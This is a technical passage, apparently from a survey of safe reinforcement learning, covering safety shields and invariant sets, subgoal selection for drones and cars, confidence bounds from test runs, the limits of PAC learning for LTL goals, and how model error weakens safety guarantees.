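The safety check can also determine where the agent goes next. In *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* (Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a standard route planner finds waypoints for a simulated quadcopter, and a trained policy flies the quadcopter towards whatever subgoal it receives. The planner ignores how the quadcopter moves, so using the next waypoint as the subgoal can lead it to hit an obstacle beside the route.

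The method picks a new subgoal every tenth of a second. It places five candidates along the line between the last waypoint and the next, ranging from up to five metres behind the drone to up to five metres ahead. Starting with the candidate closest to the next waypoint, it computes the states the drone could reach within one second if the policy steered it towards that candidate. It uses the first candidate for which none of these states touches an obstacle. If all five fail, it reports that the drone needs outside help.

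In 1,000 simulated flights among stationary obstacles, the new method had no failures, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Failures include collisions, running out of time and finding no safe subgoal. Flying straight to the waypoints failed in 338 flights. An earlier method that also checks subgoals failed in four, but took an average of 30.5 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 18.0 for the new method. When obstacles moved across the route at half a metre per second, the new method failed in 66 flights, the earlier one in 163 and flying straight in 570.

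The method needs the drone's dynamics and the obstacles' positions and movements, but not a separate safe controller. It doesn't strictly guarantee safety because, to save time, it computes the policy's reaction only at the centre of each set of possible states. It also checks only one second ahead. The car at 20 m/s takes four seconds to stop, so a one-second check would miss a cliff 30 metres ahead, even though the car could no longer stop in time. A slow drone is in less danger of this, but the method doesn't prove that a state is still safe after the second has passed.

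Potteiger and colleagues use the check only after training. They train the policy in an environment without obstacles, so it cannot hit any while it learns.

### Safe but stuck

A shield can block every route to a subgoal, so the agent can fail its task even though the safety guarantee holds. The safeguarded drone avoided collisions but didn't reach its goal in 16.6% of its test episodes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reports an extreme case. Its shield allows an action only if a model learned from samples predicts that a simple backup controller could then return the robot to a small invariant set. (The next section covers such models.) On a simulated one-legged hopper, the shield intervened at every one of the 1,000 steps. The hopper collected all 1,000 points for staying upright and apparently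 none for moving forward.

On another task, a cart had to move at a given speed while keeping a pole upright. The shielded agent had an average return of 30.7 and no failures at the end of training. A method that limits only expected cost had a return of 171.0 but was safe in only 81% of runs. The shielded agent also violated the safety rules on some tasks early in training, while its model was still inaccurate.

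In a system without noise, a shield built on the largest invariant set never blocks a safe route to a subgoal inside that set. If the car can safely reach such a subgoal, it can stay safe for ever from there, and therefore from every earlier state on the route. All those states then belong to the largest invariant set, so the shield allows every action along the way.

A shield that uses a smaller safe set can keep the agent from a subgoal it could reach safely. If the designer assumes that the brakes manage only 2 m/s², the shield requires 100 metres of road at 20 m/s instead of 40. Suppose the next subgoal is a ramp 60 metres before the edge, which the car has to enter at 20 m/s. The car could do so safely, but the shield would make it slow down. Goodall and Belardinelli explain their results similarly, writing that the practical performance of their shield depends critically on the quality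 of the backup controller and the size of the invariant set. A better backup controller enlarges the set of states that the shield accepts, as the learned one did for Yun and colleagues' drone.

### Learning behind a shield

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield doesn't have to make learning worse, which researchers have worried about because a shielded agent can't try everything. The theorem assumes a *perfect* shield, which replaces an action only if some possible next state lies outside the largest invariant set. If training starts inside that set, the agent never leaves it. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems still converges with the shield, and the policy it approaches, combined with the shield, does as well as the best policy that never fails.

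The proof treats the shield as part of the environment. The agent then faces another Markov decision process, so the usual convergence results apply. Because the shield leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces every unsafe one, the possible behaviours are exactly those of policies that never fail. The best behaviour in the shielded environment is therefore the best safe behaviour in the original one.

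Nobody can compute a perfect shield for most robots, so Oh and colleagues tested approximations on a simulated car in two tasks with walls or pillars. They first trained a fallback policy for staying safe. One shield simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action if the car then came safely to a stop. With this shield, there were no violations in five training runs on each task. A faster shield used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with no shield. With either shield, the agents' final reward was at least as high as without one.

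On the task of circling quickly near a wall, the simulating shield also made learning faster, probably because the agent spent less time on attempts that would have ended at the wall. The violation counts exclude the fallback policy's training, which took place earlier in the simulator. The simulating shield needs to predict the car's motion at every step, which is easy in a simulator but requires an accurate model on a real car.

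The theorem applies to the policy only when it runs with its shield. In the experiments, the agent recorded the action it had proposed with the result of the action the shield allowed. An agent trained this way can learn that accelerating towards a wall is harmless, because the shield always makes the car brake. Without the shield, the same policy could drive into the wall, much as Yun and colleagues' drone crossed its ceiling without its final layer. Goodall and Belardinelli also found that their learned policy was unsafe on its own. Oh and colleagues recommend keeping the same shield in place after training.

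To make a policy depend less on the shield, a designer can penalise the agent for needing corrections. Shao and colleagues included the distance between the proposed and corrected plans in the reward. After training, the car needed a correction in only 3.3% of decisions, but the drone still needed one in 90.6%, apparently because the penalty wasn't enough in a crowded tunnel.

### Putting subgoals inside the invariant set

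The designer can prevent some blocking by choosing subgoals that the car can reach without being stopped by the shield. A subgoal region that requires the car to be 30 metres from the cliff and moving at 20 m/s lies outside the largest invariant set, so a shield built on that set will never let the car reach it. If the region includes only speeds up to $\sqrt{10 \times 30} \approx 17.3$ m/s, the car has enough room to stop from every state in it.

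In an abstract graph, the safe set may change from one edge to the next, so the subgoal region has to lie inside the invariant set for the next edge as well. If the final 10 metres of road are forbidden during the next subtask, the car has only 20 metres left when it reaches the subgoal, and its speed limit there drops to $\sqrt{10 \times 20} \approx 14.1$ m/s. A shield based only on the current edge would let the car arrive at 17 m/s, and the shield for the next edge would take over too late to stop it before the forbidden stretch.

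### Subgoals with only a limit on cost

Other methods use subgoals to help the agent explore but limit only its cumulative cost. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov et al., 2024) introduces one such method, SPEIS. One network learns to propose subgoals, and the main policy learns to act as it would if it were heading for them. After training, the main policy runs without the subgoal network. Each step within 0.3 metres of an obstacle costs 1, and training pushes the expected discounted total towards a limit of 3. The agent still learns about collisions by experiencing them, and each one ends the episode with a penalty of 100.

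The next table gives success rates, followed by collision rates, for the trained policies on four simulated robots:

| Robot | SPEIS | Subgoals, no cost limit | Cost limit, no subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 92.5% / 2.5% | 88.6% / 11.1% | 53.6% / 3.5% |
| Car | 74.8% / 5.1% | 75.8% / 23.9% | 56.2% / 4.1% |
| Four-legged robot | 79.2% / 5.8% | 74.1% / 20% | 2% / 10% |
| Sweeping robot | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 47% / 0% |

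The cost limit greatly reduced collisions for the first three robots, and the subgoals prevented most of the drop in success that the limit would otherwise have caused. But a collision rate of 5% would be unacceptable for a real car, and nothing in the method prevents a higher rate during training.

An agent can also have a low collision rate without completing its task. In narrow corridors where a simulated vehicle had to turn twice, the agent with a cost limit and no subgoals had no collisions and no successes, while SPEIS succeeded in 84% of runs and collided in 2%. The cost limit alone doesn't explain the difference, because an agent with neither a limit nor subgoals also had no collisions and no successes.

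Ganai and colleagues argue that a cost budget is unsuitable for hard constraints such as avoiding collisions. Their method maximises reward where the agent can avoid all violations. Elsewhere, it tries to keep the total cost low and return to the feasible set. They prove that training almost surely converges to a locally optimal policy for this objective, but this guarantee again applies only to the end of training.

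On one obstacle course in Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 experiments, the method that limits expected cost earned the highest return, 34.2, but none of its runs were safe at the end of training. The shielded agent earned 22.9 and was safe in every run.

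## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics are known only from samples?

A shield that prevents every collision needs a model of the environment. Without one, a designer can only run the agent and count collisions, which supports a safety claim only up to some level of confidence.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a policy completes its subtask in all of 300 independent test runs. If its true failure rate is $q$, the probability of this result is $(1-q)^{300}$, which is below 5% when $q$ exceeds 0.00994. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For $n$ runs without a failure, the upper bound at this confidence level is about $3/n$, so showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

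Even a few failures lower the success rate that can be claimed. If a policy fails three of 300 runs, its measured success rate is 99%, but at the same confidence, the runs show only that its true success rate is at least 97.4%.

Suppose a task has five subtasks, and the policy for each passes 300 runs without a failure. If the lower bound on each subtask's success rate holds with 99% confidence, all five bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the 300 runs give a lower bound of 0.9848 per subtask, and multiplying the five bounds gives $0.9848^5 \approx 0.926$ for the whole task. If the whole sequence is run 300 times without a failure instead, the lower bound for the task is 0.99 at 95% confidence.

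The gap comes from bounding each subtask's success probability separately. If the success probabilities are $p_1, \dots, p_5$, all 1,500 subtask runs succeed with probability $(p_1p_2p_3p_4p_5)^{300}$, which is below 5% unless the product is at least 0.99. So a tester who decides in advance to pool the runs can also claim 0.99 for the whole task, but this simple argument works only if no run fails. In the labyrinth, Neary and colleagues required a success rate of 0.99 on each of five subtasks and estimated each rate from 300 runs. If each policy had failed three times, the forecast for the whole task would be 0.951, but separate bounds would support only about 0.85. A whole-task test with the same measured success rate of 95%, from 15 failures in 300 runs, would support about 0.92.

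Testing a policy repeatedly until it passes overstates its success rate. A policy with a true success rate of 98% scores 99% or better in about 15% of 300-run tests. If it is tested after each of ten rounds of training that don't improve it, the chance of at least one such score is about 80%. The training loop of Neary and colleagues stops as soon as the forecast exceeds the target, so it could stop after a lucky test. Testing the final policy on fresh runs after training avoids this problem.

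### What testing by parts gains

The main gain from testing policies separately is that the results can be reused across tasks. Suppose a designer chains ten policies into fifty different tasks of five subtasks each. Testing each policy 300 times takes 3,000 short runs. If none fails, the separate limits together give a lower bound of about 0.915 on the success rate of all fifty tasks, with 95% joint confidence. Testing every task 300 times would take 15,000 runs, each about five times as long. This reduction in testing depends on the condition from earlier sections that each policy's success rate holds from the states where the previous policy leaves the agent.

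Testing each policy separately also finds weak policies sooner. If each of the first four policies succeeds half the time, one whole run in sixteen reaches the fifth subtask, so 300 runs test the fifth policy about 19 times. In separate tests, the fifth policy gets 300 runs, and the results show which policy needs more training.

### Why samples can miss the worst entry state

These confidence limits apply to an average over the tested starting states, but Neary and colleagues' theorem requires a success rate that holds from every entry state. In their grid version of the labyrinth, each subtask has finitely many entry states, so a tester could run the policy 300 times from each one.

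A continuous region has infinitely many entry states. If the policy always fails from a patch of one square centimetre in an entry region one metre square, 300 random starts have only a 3% chance of hitting the patch. The patch could be even smaller, so no number of random starts can bound the worst case.

Tests from a finite number of states can bound the success probability across a whole region if we assume that it varies smoothly. Suppose it changes by at most 0.5 per metre. The tester can then choose a grid of 1,296 states so that every entry state is within two centimetres of one of them. About 1,000 runs from each, all without failure, would show with 95% joint confidence that the success probability is at least 0.99 at every tested state, and therefore at least 0.98 everywhere in the region. This takes about 1.3 million runs when the state has two coordinates. The ball in the labyrinth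 has four, two for position and two for velocity, and a grid with the same maximum distance to a tested state would need over six million starting states.

The tester also has to justify the figure of 0.5 per metre. Samples alone can't confirm it, because they would probably miss the small patch that violates it. Near the edge of a doorway, the success probability might jump, since a slight sideways shift can make the ball hit the frame instead of rolling through.

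### Restarting from any visited state

Training or testing a later subtask requires getting the agent to that subtask's starting states. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that DIRL can try any action from any state it has already visited. A simulator can do this by saving its state and reloading it. A real robot can drive back to roughly the same place, but it can't restore its exact speed, motor temperature and grip on the floor.

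For systems that can only start at the beginning of the task, Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest running the earlier policies in order until the robot reaches the required region, and starting again if it fails on the way. The states in which it arrives then follow the correct entry distribution.

Replay makes training slower. On a path with eight subtasks of equal length, one practice run per subtask takes eight subtask lengths with restarts. With replay it takes $1 + 2 + \dots + 8 = 36$, because a practice run of the eighth subtask must first go through the other seven. If each earlier policy succeeds 90% of the time, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the total rises to about 47. With replay, training time therefore grows at least with the square of the path length, whereas DIRL's experiments with restarts showed roughly linear growth. Replay on a real robot can also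 crash it.

Replay only produces entry states that the earlier policies reach, so it suits training on the entry distribution but not testing every permitted entry state. It also can't replace Hoshino and Nakahira's training schedule for their drifting car, because that schedule started the car close to the target before the car could get there.

Even replay requires resetting the system. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes this weaker access as a simulator with two functions. One returns the system to its initial state, and the other carries out an action and reports the next state. The paper notes that the simulator can be the real robot. Resetting it may then require someone to carry it back or repair it.

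### Goals that no number of samples can settle

Better access to the environment doesn't solve every problem. Suppose a robot must eventually get out of a room with a closed door. In one building the door never opens, while in another it opens with probability one in a million at each step. The robot's success probability is 0 in the first building and 1 in the second, yet 10,000 steps look the same in both 99% of the time.

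Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that this difficulty affects every LTL goal without a fixed time limit. Their criterion for learnability is a version of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an error probability $\delta$. In every environment with finitely many states and actions, the algorithm must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose success probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of states and the number of actions, and may not depend on the transition probabilities, which the algorithm doesn't know.

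By their Theorem 1, a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if there is a fixed number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the formula is true. "Stay in the room for the next two steps" meets this condition. "Eventually reach the goal" and "Never enter the trap" don't, because however large $H$ is, a run that hasn't reached the goal or entered the trap within $H$ steps might still do so later.

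The proof uses two environments, each with a waiting state, a goal and a trap. The robot has two buttons. In the first environment, the left button takes it to the goal with probability $p$, and the right button takes it to the trap with probability $p$. Otherwise it stays where it is. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. In either environment, a robot that always presses the correct button eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.

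For any policy, the success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, because whichever button finally moves the robot leads to the goal in exactly one of them. With a tolerance below one half, no policy is therefore good enough in both. Until the algorithm sees the robot leave the waiting state, its data have the same probability in both environments, so in at least one of them it picks a good policy at most half the time. The probability of seeing no exit in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$. To be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, the algorithm therefore needs

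$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta, \quad\text{or}\quad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this gives the following minimum numbers of samples:

| Chance of leaving per step | Chance that 10,000 steps show no exit | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 230 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 23,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 2.3 billion |

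All these environments have three states and two actions, so the criterion allows the same number of samples for each. Any such number is too low when $p$ is small enough. The argument covers algorithms that can sample any action from any state, so DIRL's restarts don't avoid the problem.

Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every other formula without a fixed time limit. Each such formula has a pattern that would make it true or false if repeated forever, but after any finite number of repetitions, what happens next can still reverse the result. They replace the waiting state with a loop of states that produces this pattern. The loop has two exits, one that makes the formula true and one that makes it false.

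They also tested combinations of five methods for turning LTL into rewards and three learning algorithms. As they lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 in the environment with two buttons, the algorithms needed more samples to find a near-optimal policy in 90% of attempts. The algorithms eventually found good policies, but the theorem implies that we can't know in advance how many samples they will need.

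In the same year, Alur and colleagues published a proof that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all safety goals, or for all goals of reaching some region. The kind of guarantee they consider applies to an algorithm that keeps proposing policies forever, and it limits how many of those policies may be more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best. Yang and colleagues point out that this proof needs only one unlearnable safety goal, while their own covers each formula separately and so shows exactly which formulas are learnable.

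A reach-avoid subtask without a deadline can't be learned with this guarantee. The SPECTRL construct "achieve $b$" has no deadline, so the theorem applies to the abstract graph's edges as Jothimurugan and colleagues define them. Yang and colleagues do count SPECTRL among the learnable languages if the length of each run has a fixed limit.

### Setting a deadline or discounting

A deadline works because very rare events matter little in a short run. If the robot with two buttons has 10,000 steps and $p$ is one in a million, it reaches the goal in only about 1% of runs even with the correct button. If an algorithm can't tell the buttons apart, picking the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most one percentage point.

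For finite environments, Yang and colleagues derive a number of samples that always suffices. It has terms in $H^3$ and $H^4$, where $H$ is the deadline, and it also grows with the size of the automaton that tracks the formula. For a reach-avoid subtask, the automaton has to count the steps up to the deadline, so it needs slightly more than $H$ states. The $H^4$ term also contains the square of the automaton's size, so doubling a long deadline can multiply the number of samples by up to about 64.

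The designer has to choose the deadline, and any later success counts as a failure. This is usually acceptable for a subtask such as driving to the next room, and Neary and colleagues build a time limit into every subtask. A deadline is less satisfactory when the goal is to stay safe. A robot with a crash risk of one in a million per step survives 10,000 steps with probability 99%, but a million steps with probability only 37%.

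Discounting also limits the influence of the distant future, and PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy reaches the target at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise never does, while a second succeeds with probability 0.001 at every step and so always gets there eventually. With a reward of 1 on arrival and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first policy has value 0.9 and the second about 0.09. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 gives the second policy the higher value, 0.91, but its value drops below 0.9 again if it takes a hundred times longer to reach the target.

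Alur and colleagues prove that discounted rewards cannot always capture the goal of reaching a region when the transition probabilities are unknown. They construct an environment where, for any discounted rewards the designer chooses, some transition probabilities let a policy earn the highest reward without having the highest chance of reaching the region. This holds even if the rewards depend on the whole history. Long-run average rewards can express both reaching and safety goals exactly, but learning from them requires extra assumptions about the environment to get comparable guarantees.

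For reach-avoid subtasks, discounting gives a conservative estimate of the probability of success, because the discounted value of a single reward of 1 for arriving safely never exceeds that probability.

### Knowing something about the environment

A designer who wants to keep the original goal can add knowledge about the transition probabilities. Suppose every possible transition has probability at least 0.01. If the robot then presses a button 300 times without leaving the waiting state, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the button never leads out of that state. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that uses such a minimum probability to give a PAC guarantee.

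The minimum transition probability has to come from outside the data, for example from the design of a machine or the rules of a game. Samples can't confirm it, because they can miss a transition rarer than the assumed minimum. The assumption also makes little sense for a robot whose position varies continuously, since any exact next position usually has probability zero.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a time instead of a probability. Every run in a finite environment eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The *recurrence time* $T$ is the number of steps after which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the run has visited every state in such a group twice. $T$ must be large enough for this to hold under every policy that chooses its action from the current state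 alone. For the robot with two buttons, $T$ grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$, so knowing $T$ provides the information that the samples lack.

Their algorithm learns a model of the environment by counting. It treats any action tried fewer than $k$ times in a state as if it were sure to succeed. The best policy in this optimistic model therefore tries such actions, unless it already does well without them. The algorithm runs that policy for $T$ steps, updates the counts and repeats until it has tried every action $k$ times in every state the policy can reach.

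The required $k$ is large because small errors in the model add up. If every transition probability is off by at most $\alpha$, the probability of reaching a state within $T$ steps can be off by up to $\alpha T$ times the number of states. Perez and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small grid with a trap, where the robot had to visit two cells repeatedly. With the task's memory included, there were 12 states and four actions. They set $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and $T$ was 19. The total error can then be up to $228\alpha$, so $\alpha$ has to be about 0.0002, and their formula requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state.

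The run took 40 minutes on a laptop processor. The theorem guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the resulting policy's success probability is within $6\varepsilon = 0.3$ of the best possible. The algorithm did much better than this, and every policy that Perez and colleagues saw it return was optimal. On a second example, a chain of eight states, a much smaller $k$ was usually enough. They conclude that their bounds are probably looser than necessary.

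Checking one finished policy takes far fewer samples than finding a nearly optimal one, because it doesn't require learning what every action does in every state. With the same $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $T$, a simpler procedure in the same paper needs about 600 runs of 19 steps to estimate a given policy's success probability to within 0.1.

An upper limit on $T$ can be calculated from only a minimum transition probability, but it can be far larger than the true value. In the grid, the robot stays where it is with probability 0.2 when neither possible move is blocked. If that is the smallest transition probability, the formula of Perez and colleagues gives a limit of about 22 billion steps, while the true recurrence time is 19 steps.

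For a reach-avoid subtask, knowing $T$ is almost the same as knowing a good deadline. If a run counts as finished once it enters the target or the unsafe region, then after $T$ steps a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$ of runs has either finished or settled into a group of states from which the target will never be reached. A deadline of $T$ therefore lowers the success probability by at most $\varepsilon$. Knowing the recurrence time $T$ helps more for goals that never end, such as a patrol.

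An algorithm can also report how much it has learned. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Ashok and colleagues that runs within a time budget and returns a policy with a bound on how far that policy might be from optimal. After 10,000 steps in front of the closed door, an algorithm could report only that the success probability is between 0 and 1.

### Robots with continuous states

The PAC results above assume finitely many states, and the number of samples they require grows with the number of states. A robot with continuous coordinates almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so a method that counts visits to each state can't learn its dynamics. The model has to generalize from visited states to nearby ones, which again requires a smoothness assumption.

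The shield that Goodall and Belardinelli proposed in 2026 uses *Gaussian processes* to predict the next state and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The estimated uncertainty is small near observed data and grows further away. The shield can then allow an action only if the predictions remain safe given this uncertainty. But the estimate is reliable only if the real dynamics are about as smooth as the model assumes. On an untested patch of ice between two tested stretches of road, for example, the estimate could be far too small.

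Other recent work estimates the performance of given policies directly, without learning a model. Shabadi and Alur's 2025 sampling theorem doesn't depend on the number of states, so it applies to a drone as well as a grid, though a tight bound can take millions of samples. The theorem covers only the route and policies tested and doesn't rule out a better policy.

Fontanari and colleagues' (2026) method for learning success probabilities has no deadline and assumes that every run eventually reaches the target or the unsafe region. The two-button robot meets this assumption whenever $p$ is above zero. But if $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 steps would usually include neither outcome, and the estimate for the waiting state would stay near its initial value. Mestres and colleagues (2026) define safety over a fixed number of steps, so their constraint has the kind of time limit that Yang and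 colleagues' theorem requires.

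## What becomes of a guarantee when the environment model is wrong?

The walker's certificate depends on one fact about the environment, which is that each step goes up with probability 0.1 and down otherwise. The walker starts at 1, its target is 0, and positions from 4 upwards are unsafe. Suppose the real probability of an upward step is $p$, because someone measured it badly or the ground has changed since. On average, one step then multiplies the certificate $V(i) = 3^{i-1}$ by

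$$\frac{1-p}{3} + 3p = \frac{1+8p}{3}.$$

When $p$ is below 0.25, this factor is below 1, so $V$ still falls on average and the simple bound of $1 - 1/27 \approx 0.963$ still holds. The sharper bound of 0.992 also depends on how fast $V$ falls, so it can fail while the simple bound holds. At $p = 0.18$, the true success probability is already just below 0.992.

At $p = 0.3$, $V$ rises on average, so it no longer supports the guarantee. The walker still gets home safely with probability 0.953, compared with the claimed 0.992. The gap widens when subtasks are chained. With three such subtasks, the probability of success is $0.953^3 \approx 0.867$ instead of the claimed $0.992^3 \approx 0.976$, so the task fails more than five times as often as claimed.

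The choice of certificate affects how much error the proof can absorb:

| Certificate | Sharper bound at $p = 0.1$ | Simple bound | Simple bound holds for $p$ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{i-1}$ | 0.966 | 0.875 | 0.333 |
| $3^{i-1}$ | 0.992 | 0.963 | 0.25 |
| $8^{i-1}$ | 0.9985 | 0.998 | 0.111 |

A designer who looks only for the highest bound will choose the last row, where an upward probability of just 0.12 instead of 0.1 invalidates the proof.

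In a continuous environment, the verifier can allow for model error by requiring $V$ to fall by more at every grid point. If the real next state is always within distance $e$ of the predicted one, the error changes $V$ by at most $L_V e$, where $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V$. If the verifier requires an extra fall of $L_V e$, the proof covers every environment that close to the model. In the earlier illustration, $L_V$ was 5 and $V$ fell by 0.1 per step. An error of 0.02 could cancel that whole fall, so no grid would be fine enough for the proof. An error of 0.01 could cancel half of it, so the grid would have to be twice as fine in each dimension, which means 16 times as many points in four dimensions.

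### How far a small error can spread

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Suppose that in every state the policy can visit, the model's distribution over next states is within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. We can then draw the model's next state and the real one together in such a way that they are the same with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If we run the two side by side from the same start, they stay identical for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Only runs that have separated can end differently, so

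$$|\Pr_{\text{real}}[\text{success}] - \Pr_{\text{model}}[\text{success}]| \ \le\ 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \ \le\ n\varepsilon.$$

An error of 0.001 per step over 200 steps can therefore shift the success probability by up to 0.2 (0.18 with the exact formula). If the success probability is proved to be at least 0.99 in the model, it is guaranteed to be at least only about 0.8 in reality. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding formula for a property that a policy certainly satisfies in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the property holds in reality over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

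$n$ counts the steps of the whole task, so dividing the task into subtasks doesn't reduce the error. For the guarantee to lose at most one percentage point over 200 steps, $\varepsilon$ has to be at most 0.00005. Measuring a transition probability near 0.1 that accurately takes around 140 million observations of that one transition.

The bound can be exact. If a robot's motor has a 0.001 probability of failing permanently at each step and the model omits this, the success rate of a 200-step task drops by the full 18% that the bound allows. For the walker, the bound is far too pessimistic. The change from 0.1 to 0.3 is an error of 0.2 per step, which would allow a loss of 89 percentage points over ten steps, but the walker loses about five.

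Total variation distance is useless for a robot whose model has no randomness. If the model puts the robot at 1.000 metres and the robot ends up at 1.001, the two distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. The effect of model error then depends on whether the policy corrects small deviations or amplifies them. Suppose the model is off by one millimetre at every step. The total deviation never exceeds 20 millimetres if each step brings nearby states 5% closer together, but if each step moves them 5% further apart, the bound after 200 steps is about 346 metres.

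The error also has to be small in the states the agent visits. A model fitted to ordinary driving may be accurate on average, but an agent trained in it will collect reward wherever it can, including in states where the model predicts better outcomes than the agent would really get. A low average error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that $\varepsilon$ is small for the trained policy.

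### Proving the claim for a set of models

A designer who can't determine the true model exactly can try to prove the guarantee for every model in a set. The guarantee then holds for the real environment if that environment belongs to the set.

The oldest way to account for model error is to add a bounded disturbance to a known model and assume that it may take its worst value at every step. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that engineers often have a model of the vehicle itself or can fit a safe one to recorded trajectories. The fit makes the disturbance bound large enough for the model to reproduce every recorded trajectory, but unrecorded conditions may cause disturbances beyond that bound. If the disturbance follows an unbounded probability distribution, only probabilistic guarantees are possible.

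Assuming a larger disturbance makes the guarantee more likely to hold, but it also makes the robot less useful. Models of other road users are harder to obtain because nobody knows what they will do next. Krasowski warns that unless designers specify safety tightly, only trivial actions may pass verification, such as standing still at an urban intersection.

An *interval Markov decision process* gives each transition probability a range instead of a single value. A *robust* Markov decision process allows more general sets of transition rules. In both, the proof assumes that an opponent picks the worst permitted rule at every step. If the walker moves up in 100 of 1,000 observed steps, a 95% range for $p$ is about 0.08 to 0.12. With the worst value, 0.12, the guarantee from the certificate $3^{i-1}$ falls only slightly, from 0.992 to 0.990.

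An interval model doesn't protect against transitions that it leaves out. For example, the walker might occasionally jump three positions at once. A thousand steps without a jump can't rule out a jump probability of 0.003, and adding a jump with that probability lowers the proved bound from 0.990 to 0.973. The interval model can include the jump only if someone thinks of it first.

In robots with continuous states, Gaussian processes can supply the range, as in the shield of Goodall and Belardinelli. An uncertainty band that contains the true value at 95% of states isn't enough for a proof, because a run of 200 steps could pass through ten states where it fails. The theorems therefore use wider bands that hold at all states at once with high probability, and these again depend on a smoothness assumption that the data can't confirm. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network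 Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) lists a well-known method of this type, by Berkenkamp and colleagues, among approaches that rest on "idealized assumptions which do not hold in practice".

Wu and colleagues make a different strong assumption in their own method, which represents the dynamics as a neural network. They prove that a controller stays safe for the first $K$ steps, for instance the 50 steps a drone needs to pass a group of obstacles. Training starts with short horizons and lengthens them, repeatedly revisiting starting states from which the controller violated safety or came close to it. If one controller can't cover all starting states, the method trains several. On two driving tasks and three drone tasks, they verified horizons up to ten times as long as earlier methods had, and the controllers stayed safe well beyond the verified horizons.

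The proof assumes that the network matches the true dynamics exactly. Wu and colleagues call this assumption very general because networks can represent or approximate many systems, but a network that only approximates a system doesn't satisfy it. If the network is off by a millimetre per step, the proof needs an error band around every predicted state. On a drone that amplifies deviations, that band could soon be too wide to fit between the obstacles.

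*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) looks for a policy that stays safe over a range of parameters, which describe the starting state, the dynamics and the unsafe region. In its example, a car must not hit the car in front, and one parameter is how hard it can brake in the current weather. Requiring safety under every parameter can make training pointless. A car travelling at 20 m/s with 60 metres of road left must brake at 3.3 m/s² or more to stop in time. If the range includes an icy road where the car can brake at only 1 m/s², every policy fails in the worst case, so comparing policies by their worst case can't show which is better.

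Therefore, So and colleagues search for the largest set of parameters under which some policy is safe, while training a policy for that set. Because the dynamics are deterministic, one safe run shows that a parameter is feasible. A crash may only mean that the policy is still bad, so their classifier gives more weight to safe runs. In the ideal case, it never marks an infeasible parameter as feasible. Training then concentrates on parameters that no policy has handled yet and on those that the current policy has begun to fail again.

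The method assumes that the policy receives the parameters as input. A real car would have to measure the grip of the road, and if it measured the grip of ice as that of a wet surface, it would act on the wrong parameter. The range of parameters also has to include the conditions the car will meet.

### Tests on hardware and under changed dynamics

In simulation, So and colleagues varied the parameters and measured how many conditions each trained policy could handle. Their policies handled over 50% more of the challenging conditions than those of the best existing method. This is evidence that a policy can cope with different dynamics, as long as the current dynamics are known. It doesn't prove that a policy will handle any particular condition, and the simulator could be wrong in ways that none of the parameters describe.

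Krasowski combined reinforcement learning with reachability analysis that checks actions while the vehicle is running, and tested two general methods on hardware. The tests confirmed that the checks are fast enough for real-time control, but not that the real vehicle always stays inside the predicted sets. Real systems can leave such sets, as the ball in Burridge and colleagues' work sometimes left the domains that their model predicted for it.

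Guarantees held up better in HACMS, where the model was almost exact. About a decade ago, this programme of the US defence research agency DARPA built vehicle software from formally verified components, including seL4, a small operating-system core. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that these components withstood sustained attack by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proofs concerned what the code does, which can be modelled almost exactly because a processor's designers specify how it should execute each instruction, whereas nobody specifies how air flows around a rotor.

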